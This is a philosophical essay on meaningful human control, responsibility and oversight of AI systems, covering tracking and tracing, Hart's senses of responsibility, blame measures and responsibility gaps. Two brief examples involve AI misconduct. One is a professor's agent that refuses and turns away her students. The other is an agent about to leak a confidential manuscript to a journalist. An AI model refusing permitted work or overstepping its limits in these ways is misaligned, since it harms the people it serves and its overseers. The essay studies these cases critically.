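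In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base an account of such control on the philosophy of free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may recognise a strong reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to, because the process that keeps them indoors does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to actions that people carry out through machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

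They call one of these tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. This is a claim about what would happen if things were different, so a good record does not establish it. They describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and seemed to do so without error. In fact it was looking for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. To track wolves, a classifier must satisfy two conditionals across a wide range of settings:

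- If it were shown a wolf, it would answer "wolf".
- If it were shown a husky, it would not answer "wolf".

This classifier fails the second, because it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. A CT tool could fail in the same way if it had learned to recognise the scanner used for emergency patients instead of the bleeding.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that someone is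 able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to identify a culprit afterwards.

### A car that obeys and still fails

The tracking condition doesn't specify which reasons a system should respond to. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what the system does. Proximal reasons are simple and immediate, such as a driver's intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and usually earlier, such as the plan to get home safely. The norms and values of a society are even more distal. A proximal reason need not be close to the action in absolute time. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars waits about 14 minutes for it to respond, but the intention to turn is still more proximal than the plan for the journey.

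Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car obeyed every proximal instruction. It would have slowed if the driver had braked, and it would have returned the steering to him if he had touched the wheel. But he also planned to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that plan. It could not detect the lorry or recognise that the driver was not ready to take over. They suggest that a car designed to track the plan could have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings.

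AI agents can fail in the same way over a longer period. The professor's agent had a good proximal reason for each refusal but did not track a distal one, her commitment to her students. Baum and colleagues present their normative agenda as a way to get an agent to track distal reasons.

### Unwatched systems and watched ones

A system can meet both conditions without a driver or remote operator watching it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a self-driving vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. Planners could give such vehicles separate lanes, which would keep them out of situations where they would fail to respond to the relevant reasons. If the engineers and planners understand the vehicle's limits and accept that others will hold them responsible for it, the vehicle also meets the tracing condition.

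Weapons are a harder case. Roorda argued that an autonomous weapon can remain under control without an operator at the moment of attack if commanders follow proper targeting procedures beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that this is possible in principle, but doubt that procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether civilians may be present, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place and whether the enemy could tamper with it. A commander who is officially required to consider all this may still lack the knowledge to do so. People who rely on computers may also feel less responsible for the results.

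A system can fail the standard even when someone is watching it, if knowledge and responsibility lie with different people. Suppose the CT tool's engineers know that it often misses small bleeds but assume the radiologist will be responsible for any mistake. The radiologist accepts responsibility for every report but has had little training with the tool and overestimates it. Someone is watching each case, but neither the engineers nor the radiologist satisfies both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

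Watching is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control, but oversight still has a role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, so someone has to verify that it is, and do so again when conditions change. If cyclists start using the separate lanes, for example, the vehicles may stop responding to the relevant human reasons, and without monitoring nobody will find out until there is a crash.

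One difficulty with this account is that tracking does not specify whose reasons count. Legislators and designers can therefore be among those in control, which Manheim and Homewood would not accept because they exclude governance from control. People who disagree about whose reasons matter will also disagree about whether a system is under control at all. Another difficulty is that control in this sense does not make a system good. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and it does what the commander wants, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count both of their conditions for control as met.

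Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that a system should track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action, and not just the reasons that motivate the people in charge. This would exclude the unlawful attack, but it creates a problem for assigning responsibility. On many moral theories, the fact that an action would prevent suffering is a reason for everyone, so a system that tracks it is not tracking any particular person's reasons. Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons belong to people because of their roles. The professor has a duty to her students as their supervisor, so an agent that tracks this duty is tracking her reasons. They accept that this reply limits the theory to cases in which someone has such a role.

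## When an overseer is responsible

The professor has a duty to her students before anything goes wrong, and this duty is one kind of responsibility. If her agent then turns a student away, people may also ask whether she caused this, deserves blame for it or owes the student anything. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished such senses of "responsible" in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), and many later lists of them, including those for AI, derive from his.

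### One missed bleed, five senses

Suppose a hospital lets the CT tool file its own reports ten minutes after each scan, unless the radiologist on night duty rewrites them first. One night the tool misses a small bleed, the radiologist does not rewrite the report, and the patient goes home and suffers brain damage.

The radiologist was responsible for checking the reports. This is role responsibility, which *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) divides into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. The tool also has a task, but on this account it has no duties, because it cannot choose to act differently.

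She was also at least partly causally responsible for the brain damage. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. Her silence, the tool's error and the hospital's decision to let reports be filed automatically all meet this test, which does not rank them.

She had the capacity for responsibility that a small child lacks. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, describes Hart's idea of this capacity as the ability to understand the considerations relevant to one's actions and to direct one's own behaviour.

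It is less clear that she was morally responsible. Following the philosopher Gary Watson, Porter and colleagues distinguish being the author of what happened from being open to moral sanction for it, such as blame. (They call being open to sanction "accountability", although it does not require a forum.)

Finally, someone may be liable, meaning that the law can make them pay compensation or punish them. The liable party could be the hospital rather than the radiologist. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having helped cause the outcome.

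The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, has a different list of senses of responsibility. It leaves out capacity and includes "virtue responsibility", or how trustworthy a person or organisation is.

### What an assignment settles

Role responsibility concerns what a person must see to in the future, while blame and liability concern what has already happened. The hospital can give the radiologist role responsibility with a single email putting her on the night rota, but the email does not by itself make her blameworthy for a bleed she later misses.

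The hospital can also assign the duty badly. Porter and colleagues propose that a role responsibility should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. For example, they think it is unrealistic to expect someone to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. If three hundred reports arrive during the radiologist's ten-hour shift, she has two minutes for each, and the system will probably file some automatically while she is reading others.

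Sometimes an overseer lacks power rather than time. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a "double bind" in which an operator has a role but not the authority to control the process. The operator may then become what Madeleine Clare Elish called a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure they could do little about.

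After a harm, the assignment limits what the radiologist can be asked about. Baum and colleagues adopt the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had to guard against beforehand. The radiologist must answer for the reports she was supposed to check, but not for the supplier's choice of training data.

A person can have to answer for something without being to blame for it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) gives the example of someone who drives into your parked car. You can expect the driver to explain, and could criticise one who shrugged and walked off, but you should not assume fault. The driver may have a justification, such as swerving to avoid a child, or an excuse, such as steering that failed despite careful maintenance. The driver is open to blame only if the explanation is missing or inadequate.

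According to Duff, philosophers often analyse moral responsibility in terms of control and knowledge. If you break a vase because a running child knocks you into it, you lack control. If you break it by opening a door that the owner has just put it behind, you lack knowledge. In either case you help to cause the breakage but are not to blame. Many accounts treat self-control as a separate condition, because a person may have effective means of acting and still be unable to direct their own behaviour.

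People's sense of their own responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who oversaw drones without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. This is evidence about how overseers feel, and people can be more or less responsible than they think.

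### An equation for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues use these conditions to connect responsibility with effectiveness. Their argument has five steps:

1. The main objective of human oversight is to reduce risk.
2. A person can reliably reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it, they know about the risk and the action, they are able to carry the action out, and they want to.
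3. An overseer is therefore effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions.
4. A person is morally responsible for something if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it.
5. An overseer is therefore effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions.

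In short, effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2, which lists four things an overseer needs but does not show that nothing else is needed. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness this way, and they present the definition as one viable understanding among others. They deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because that depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem.

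The table shows how each condition can fail while the other three hold. In every case a factory robot is about to hit a worker, and someone has the job of preventing this.

| Condition that fails | What it requires | The case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Being able to make a relevant difference | The overseer sees the danger and presses the stop button, but the button is dead |
| Epistemic access | Knowing enough about the situation | The button works, but the screen shows only a code that the overseer cannot interpret |
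| Self-control | Being able to decide on an action and follow through | The overseer knows what to do but is too exhausted to make themselves do it |
| Fitting intentions | Wanting to reduce the risk | A saboteur understands the danger, could stop the robot and lets it continue |

The exhausted overseer is the hardest case to isolate, because tired people also notice less. Sterz and colleagues accept that someone who lacks self-control may lack knowledge and power as well. They count an overseer who reflexively slams the button milliseconds before an injury as self-controlled, though they recognise that others might deny that this was a decision.

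An overseer's intentions can also be unfitting without malice. A personnel manager may have to recruit the strongest candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If correcting the unfairness requires interviewing people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to do it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop ill-intentioned overseers, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

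The saboteur is the only person in the table who is morally responsible but ineffective. The other three are neither responsible nor effective. The equation therefore implies that the things an organisation must provide to make oversight work, such as a functioning button, a readable display and reasonable shifts, also make it fair to hold the overseer responsible. An organisation that saves money on these things cannot consistently say that the overseer should have prevented the harm.

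### Bad luck and avoidable ignorance

An overseer can meet all four conditions and still fail to prevent harm. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, give an example that fits an operator with an alarm system. One event in five is dangerous. The alarm sounds, which alone would put the chance of danger at 72 percent, but the operator's own observation alone would put it at 1 percent. Combining the two correctly gives 8 percent, so she ignores the alarm, but the event turns out to be dangerous.

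Her decision was still right given the evidence. With the costs and benefits that Douer and Meyer assume, ignoring the alarm had an expected value of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for acting on it.

Whether the operator was effective depends on how much she needed to know. If she had to know that this particular danger was real, she lacked epistemic access and was neither effective nor responsible. If she only had to know enough to decide well, she was both. Sterz and colleagues require enough knowledge to achieve the objectives of the role, not perfect knowledge, which fits either reading. The more lenient reading seems better, since otherwise nobody could tell whether an overseer was effective until the outcome was known. But on that reading "morally responsible" cannot mean "blameworthy", because this operator is responsible even though her decision was fully justified.

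Baum and colleagues would probably still expect her to give that justification. They argue that a person who delegates work to an AI agent must answer for harms within their role even when they were not at fault, which they call "strict moral answerability". The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can answer for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply, following their co-author Maximilian Kiener, that the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. On this view the operator owes an account of what she observed and how she weighed it, and a good account settles the question of blame.

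Avoidable ignorance is more of a problem for the equation. Suppose the night radiologist skipped a training session because she thought she knew the CT tool well. The session would have taught her that the tool often misses small bleeds near the base of the skull, and she now lets through a report that misses one. She was alert, wanted to protect the patient and could have rewritten the report, but she lacked the knowledge. She is therefore ineffective under Sterz and colleagues' definition, which is correct. It also means that she was not morally responsible for missing the bleed, which seems wrong.

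In a similar case from Duff, a driver whose steering fails cannot avoid the crash at that moment, but we may blame the driver for not having had the car checked. Hart's account of negligence supports the same conclusion. Greenberg explains in *What does it say about me* that Hart based responsibility for negligence on a person's capacity to do what the law requires. The radiologist was capable of attending the session.

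One could repair the definition by applying it to an earlier time. When the radiologist was invited to the training, she had the knowledge, power and self-control to accept. She was therefore responsible for her later ignorance and, through it, for the missed bleed. But the equation then fails, because she is morally responsible and well-intentioned but still ineffective. A defender could reply that her intentions were not fitting, since she skipped the session. That may be true of someone who did not care, but it is less convincing for someone who sincerely misjudged how much she knew.

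The equation therefore holds only if "morally responsible" refers to the overseer's situation during the oversight. With that restriction, it works well as a checklist for designing the job. It is less suited to an inquiry after an accident, where investigators also have to find out why the overseer did not know.

### Two reviewers

An inquiry may also have to compare several people who contributed to the same harm. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a way to do this with numbers. If an act was not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it was, the degree is

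1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this act alone. For example, if a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive and has degree 1.

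Now suppose two reviewers both approve a faulty CT report. The result depends on the hospital's rule for releasing reports.

| Rule | What would have stopped the report | *k* | Degree for each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | A refusal by either reviewer | 0 | 1 |
| One approval is enough | A refusal by both reviewers | 1 | 1/2 |

If both reviewers must approve, either could have prevented the harm alone by refusing, so each has full responsibility. If one approval is enough, each reviewer's approval would have been decisive only if the other had refused, so each has a degree of responsibility of one half.

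These numbers are not shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 2 under one rule and 1 under the other. Baum and colleagues similarly deny that holding one more person responsible leaves less responsibility for the rest. But redundancy does lower each person's degree of responsibility. With ten redundant approvals it falls to 1/10, so a hospital could reduce everyone's number by adding signatures that don't make patients safer. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that under American tort law, a wrongdoer is often no less responsible when someone else also caused the injury. They also suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

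*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which a version of the measure predicted how people attribute responsibility within groups. It did so better than a simple test of whether each person's act changed the outcome. These results support the measure as a description of how people judge responsibility, but those judgements may be unfair.

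### What the reviewers knew

The degree of responsibility depends on the actual facts, which the reviewers did not know when they had to act. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame as the expected degree of responsibility over all the situations that the person considered possible before acting. They imagine ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner, knowing that exactly one rifle is loaded but not which one. The marksman with the loaded rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought every rifle equally likely to be the loaded one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

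We can compare the two reviewers in the same way. Suppose that before approving the report, one of them thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it contains a harmful error and, independently, a 50 percent chance that her colleague will approve it.

- If both must approve, her approval contributes to harm only when there is an error and her colleague approves too. Her degree of blame is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05.
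- If one approval is enough, hers is decisive when her colleague refuses and redundant when he approves. Her degree of blame is 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½) = 0.075.

The rule that gives the reviewer more responsibility after the fact gives her less blame, because she could expect her colleague to stop half of the errors. This is partly reasonable, but it also rewards relying on other people. If both reviewers approve carelessly because each expects the other to be careful, each has a low degree of blame for a harm that either could have prevented.

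The result also depends on which beliefs go into the calculation. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The degree of blame is zero when calculated from what the doctor believed, but high when calculated from what the doctor should have known. The formula would also give two different results for the radiologist who skipped her training, and it cannot determine which is appropriate, because that requires a judgement about what she had a duty to learn.

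### The human share in a decision

Douer and Meyer's 2018 model measures something else, which is how much a person adds to the automation over many decisions. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a variable takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The human's responsibility for the final action *Z* is

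Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

where *Y* stands for everything the automation has measured, inferred and selected. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about the action that remains once one knows *Y*. In the model only the human can account for this remainder. When the person makes the final choice *X*, the formula becomes *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*).

Suppose the CT tool flags half of a set of scans. A doctor treats 90 percent of the flagged scans as urgent, and 10 percent of the others.

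- Overall, the doctor treats half of the scans as urgent, so *H*(*X*) = 1 bit.
- Given the tool's result, the doctor departs from it 10 percent of the time, so *H*(*X* | *Y*) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.
- Resp(*Z*) is therefore about 0.47/1, or 47 percent.

A doctor who always followed the tool would score 0, and one whose decisions were unrelated to the tool's results would score 100 percent.

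Douer and Meyer apply the model to an imagined weapon system in which a person makes the final decision on every target. They assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the automation is. If the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the human in telling targets from other objects, and the operator and designers value the outcomes alike, the human's responsibility drops below 20 percent. If the automation is more than three times as sensitive, the human's responsibility is close to zero. It rises when the operator and designers disagree strongly about how bad different errors are, because a rational operator then relies less on the machine.

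The operator's score is the same whether the weapon waits for authorisation or fires unless the operator objects, because the flow of information is identical and the model ignores time. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between being in the loop and on the loop is smaller than people think. This is true of the average contribution of an operator who always responds, but not of an operator who has left the room, when only the weapon that doesn't need authorisation will fire.

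An average helps little in judging a single accident, so Douer and Meyer's 2023 paper adds two measures for single events. The first estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. In the alarm example, the correct combined estimate of 8 percent was much closer to the operator's own 1 percent than to the alarm's 72 percent, which gives her nearly 80 percent of the responsibility for the information. The second rates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reasonable her choice was given what she knew, and she scores 1.

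### What the numbers omit

The average measure does not distinguish good contributions from bad ones. A doctor who overrules the CT tool 10 percent of the time scores 47 percent in the example above, whether she has spotted its mistakes or is choosing at random. One who always does the opposite of what the tool recommends scores 0, because the recommendation still determines her decision. The score could also be low for a doctor who studies every scan independently and nearly always agrees with a very accurate tool. Douer and Meyer rule out the random and contrary doctors by assuming a rational operator, but a real hospital cannot make that assumption. The average also assumes stable behaviour, so it is unreliable while a person is learning or getting tired.

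Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave a person's intentions and alternatives out of their account, though they think moral judgement requires both. A saboteur and an honest reviewer who approve the same report under the same rule therefore have the same degree of responsibility. Their degrees of blame can differ only if they have different beliefs about what will happen.

Neither approach includes duty. Suppose any one of the riders who walked past the man trapped on the escalator in Somerville could have saved him by pressing the stop button. Each rider's failure to press it then has a degree of responsibility of 1, because a single press would have changed the outcome. If an attendant employed to watch the escalator had also failed to press it, that failure would also have a degree of 1. Most people would judge the attendant more harshly, because the attendant had accepted that role before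 the man fell.

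## Whether oversight closes responsibility gaps

AI can cause harm in ways that nobody foresaw or could have stopped. Such a harm leaves a responsibility gap if it seems that someone should be responsible for it but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Many people hope that appointing an overseer will provide someone to hold responsible, as employing an attendant does when an escalator injures a rider.

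### Machines that keep learning

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias began with how people already divide responsibility for the things they use. If you burn your house down with an ordinary candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias explained this in terms of control. Users learn what a product will do from its instructions, whether written or generally understood, and this transfers control of the product from the manufacturer to them.

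A machine that learns while it operates upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. One day they leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. It is not an ordinary defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

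1. People are responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternative actions.
2. When a machine learns as it operates, its makers and users cannot predict or control everything it does.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Matthias thought that society would not give up such machines and would therefore have to find a way to deal with the gap in its morals and laws.

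Whether the conclusion follows depends on how specific the required knowledge is. The manufacturer could have known that the lifts would occasionally strand someone, though not that they would strand this executive on this day. Matthias dismissed such statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee that a particular machine will avoid errors. Yet a driver who speeds past a school is responsible for hitting a child even without knowing which child would step into the road. Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but he treated this as a separate point, while many of his critics think it is the main one.

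### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Matthias considered only culpability, meaning whether anyone deserves blame. They distinguish four gaps. They also point out that large organisations could produce gaps long before machines could learn, because many people each contribute a little to the result. The table's last column adds an assessment of what an overseer could do about each gap.

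| Gap | What is missing | Example | What an overseer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Fill the gap only for failures the overseer could have noticed and stopped |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | A doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI | Help, if the overseer understands the system well enough to explain its part |
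| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to a public forum | A state's welfare software makes mistakes, and the private contractor cannot or will not say why | Little, unless the overseer can get the contractor's information and has to report on it |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to do it | A technology manager sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy is not her job | Take on part of the duty, though the manager still has hers |

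Appointing an overseer helps most with active responsibility, because it makes preventing harm somebody's job, but it does not give that person the skill or courage to do the job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know that they must use a new AI weapon lawfully but still break the law, because they have had too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

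### A human to take responsibility

The simplest way to close a culpability gap is to have a person approve what the machine does and take responsibility for it. Matthias considered this for a program that diagnoses lung cancer and called it "the trivial solution". He rejected it because the program was meant for places with no expert to check it. He also thought people could not supervise a machine that has better information than they do, or one that works too fast to follow, such as the controller of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building.

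This objection does not apply where experts and machines work side by side, as radiologists do with the CT tool. But an overseer who is present may still lack the control or knowledge that responsibility requires. Suppose a hospital has a night nurse sign off the tool's scores, although she has no training in reading scans. She cannot tell when a score is wrong, so by Matthias's own premise she is not responsible for a missed bleed, and the gap remains despite her signature. If a radiologist with enough time reads each scan instead, the gap closes for errors that the radiologist could recognise. It closes because of the reading, and the signature records who had the duty to do it.

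People may still blame an overseer who could do little. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a human operator on board. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the system warned her 0.2 seconds before impact. She was allegedly watching her phone, so she was not simply a victim of the design, and prosecutors charged her. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that blame also belongs to Uber, which chose to test unsafe features on public roads, and to the state authorities, who permitted the tests to attract technology companies.

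This suggests looking for responsible people earlier in the process. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a military commander who uses a weapon knowing it is unpredictable can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. The commander need not understand how the weapon works, only how unreliable it is. Likewise, a hospital director who lets the CT tool file its own reports, knowing it often misses small bleeds, is a better candidate for blame than the nurse.

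### Doubts about the gap

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, some harms are blameless, and blame for others falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They see the real problem as machines that pose a morally unacceptable level of risk. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies that technology creates such a gap. He therefore disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt or scale back AI because of it and with optimists who want to bridge it.

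*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs 2022) raises two challenges that cast doubt on pessimism about these gaps without rejecting it outright. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne takes Königs to accept that autonomous robots create gaps but to deny that these need be a problem. Champagne replies that an unproblematic gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The word "gap" does imply that something is missing, but this does not establish that anything is missing in a particular case. If a bridge collapses even though everyone took reasonable care, people may call it an accident and not look for a culprit. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, would treat AI in the same way, provided that engineers make it as safe as is technically feasible and keep the risk to each person low. Santoni de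 Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but they worry that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers might end up setting the standard by which others judge them.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. The argument starts from tragic choices, in which no option satisfies every serious moral claim. Suppose two patients need the last intensive-care bed. A doctor who chooses between them may carry the burden for years, but if a machine chooses, perhaps nobody has to. This benefits the doctor, though the family of the patient who dies may want a person to have made the choice. The argument also gives no reason to welcome the gap left by a missed bleed, where there was a right answer and the tool got it wrong.

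In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to a dispute older than AI, about how far responsibility depends on reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. People who think responsibility is mainly about deserving resentment will find a gap wherever everybody took proper care, while those who think it is mainly about owing others an explanation may find none.

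### Explaining a decision and tracing its cause

Chiodo and colleagues argue that as human involvement in a decision increases, it becomes harder to find out whose contribution made it go wrong. If a doctor uses a program and makes only one decision, at the end, it is clear what the doctor did. If the doctor and the program exchange questions and answers throughout, each answer affects what the program asks next, and each question affects how the doctor sees the case. The questions and answers make the process easier to follow, but in a long exchange it is harder to tell which step led to the failure. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off "unavoidable" and doubt that even a complete log would always resolve it.

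They do not prove this, and their own model may allow a partial solution. The program in the model is deterministic, so the same input and the same answers always produce the same behavior. An investigator who has kept the input and all the answers can therefore rerun a case with one answer changed.

Suppose the CT tool asks whether the patient has had a head injury, and the doctor wrongly answers no. After a few more questions, the tool recommends sending the patient home. When the investigator changes the answer to yes, the tool asks when the injury happened, which the doctor was not asked that night. The investigator can try every possible reply. If all of them lead to a second reading of the scan, the wrong answer was decisive. If only some do, the outcome depends on what the doctor would have said next, which can't be determined from the log.

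Ten yes-or-no questions give at most 1,024 sequences of answers, few enough for a computer to check them all. Free-text answers have no such limit. A system that uses random numbers can be rerun exactly only if somebody recorded them, and rerunning an agent that emails strangers would also require simulating how they would have replied. Better records therefore reduce the trade-off but do not remove it. In some cases the investigator will find that several answers were each necessary for the harm. The causes are then known, but people still have to judge who was at fault.

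The trade-off is also weaker for simple arrangements than Chiodo and colleagues suggest. These arrangements make it easy to find a person to hold responsible, but it may be the wrong person. When a doctor accepts an unexplained score that turns out to be wrong, an investigator can easily see who accepted it but not why it was wrong, and needs to know why in order to judge the supplier.

Courts can sometimes compensate victims without establishing who caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues describe British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, in workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos. Doctors could not tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the courts held employers liable for having materially increased the risk. An employer responsible for 30 percent of a worker's exposure might pay 30 percent of the damages. A later law let victims of the disease recover everything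 from one employer, who could then seek contributions from the rest. Chiodo and colleagues suggest a similar approach to failures of AI, so that a supplier who used biased data or a hospital that overworked its staff could not leave the overseer to take all the blame. But dividing the damages would be harder, because biased data and tired staff have no common measure like years of exposure.

### Oversight as the duty itself

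Baum and colleagues think that the usual approach invites gaps. If people design oversight first and ask later who is responsible when it fails, they need some bridge between oversight and responsibility, and the bridge may turn out to be missing. They argue that anticipatory oversight, in which a principal writes and keeps revising an agenda for an AI agent, needs no bridge. Their argument has three premises:

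1. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to guard against the harms that one's activities impose on others, and people have this duty because of their roles.
2. Anticipatory oversight is also grounded in roles, because the agenda sets out the reasons that the principal's roles give her.
3. When the activity is using an AI agent, writing and maintaining the agenda is what guarding against those harms consists in.

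They conclude that, for a principal, genuinely practising anticipatory oversight is the same thing as carrying out her forward-looking duty. On this view, a professor who keeps a good agenda for her agent is meeting her responsibility, not merely doing something similar or providing evidence that she meets it.

The premise about duty works well for drivers and surgeons, who are among the examples given for it. It is less obvious for someone who runs an agent at home for fun and belongs to no relevant profession or institution. That person also has a duty to keep the agent from harassing strangers, and would have it even if no role explained it. If using an agent counts as a role, as driving does, then almost any activity creates a role, and roles no longer explain much.

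The premise about the agenda is plausible if the principal writes it in good faith, but two things can have the same source without being identical. The professor's job gives her both a duty to mark exams and a duty to supervise students, and these are different duties. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that guarding against harm consists only of keeping the agenda.

That claim seems too strong. Suppose the professor happens to see that the agent is about to send a confidential manuscript to a journalist, although none of the agenda's escalation triggers has gone off. She clearly ought to stop it, but doing so is neither writing nor revising an agenda. Baum and colleagues could answer that they include monitoring in the practice. They also include the decision not to use an agent that nobody can properly oversee. But the more they include, the closer the premise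 comes to the truism that guarding against harm consists in doing whatever guards against harm, which doesn't tell the professor when she has done enough.

The claim is still useful in a weaker form, in which keeping the agenda is the main part of the principal's duty and provides a standard for judging her conduct. After a harm, people would ask whether the agenda protected what her roles required her to protect, and whether she inspected the agent's work as often as the risks warranted. They would not ask whether she foresaw the particular message that did the damage, so the standard avoids the demand for specific foresight that produced Matthias's gap. It also leaves room for other people's duties, such as the provider's duty to supply an agent that someone can oversee.

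### Answering without fault

An agent may cause harm even when its principal has done everything her duty requires. Under strict moral answerability, an idea that Baum and colleagues take from Kiener, she must still answer for that harm. According to Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2025), causing a harm and having a duty to guard against harms of that type are together sufficient to make a person morally answerable for it.

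Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child despite having taken every reasonable precaution. It would be callous for the driver to say that the accident had nothing to do with him and walk away. He owes the parents an account of what happened and of the care he took, and perhaps an apology. The account may be very short and need not be technical. Strict answerability takes its name from strict liability in law, where proof of care makes no difference to whether someone must pay or face punishment. In strict answerability, however, such proof is a good answer and protects the driver from blame.

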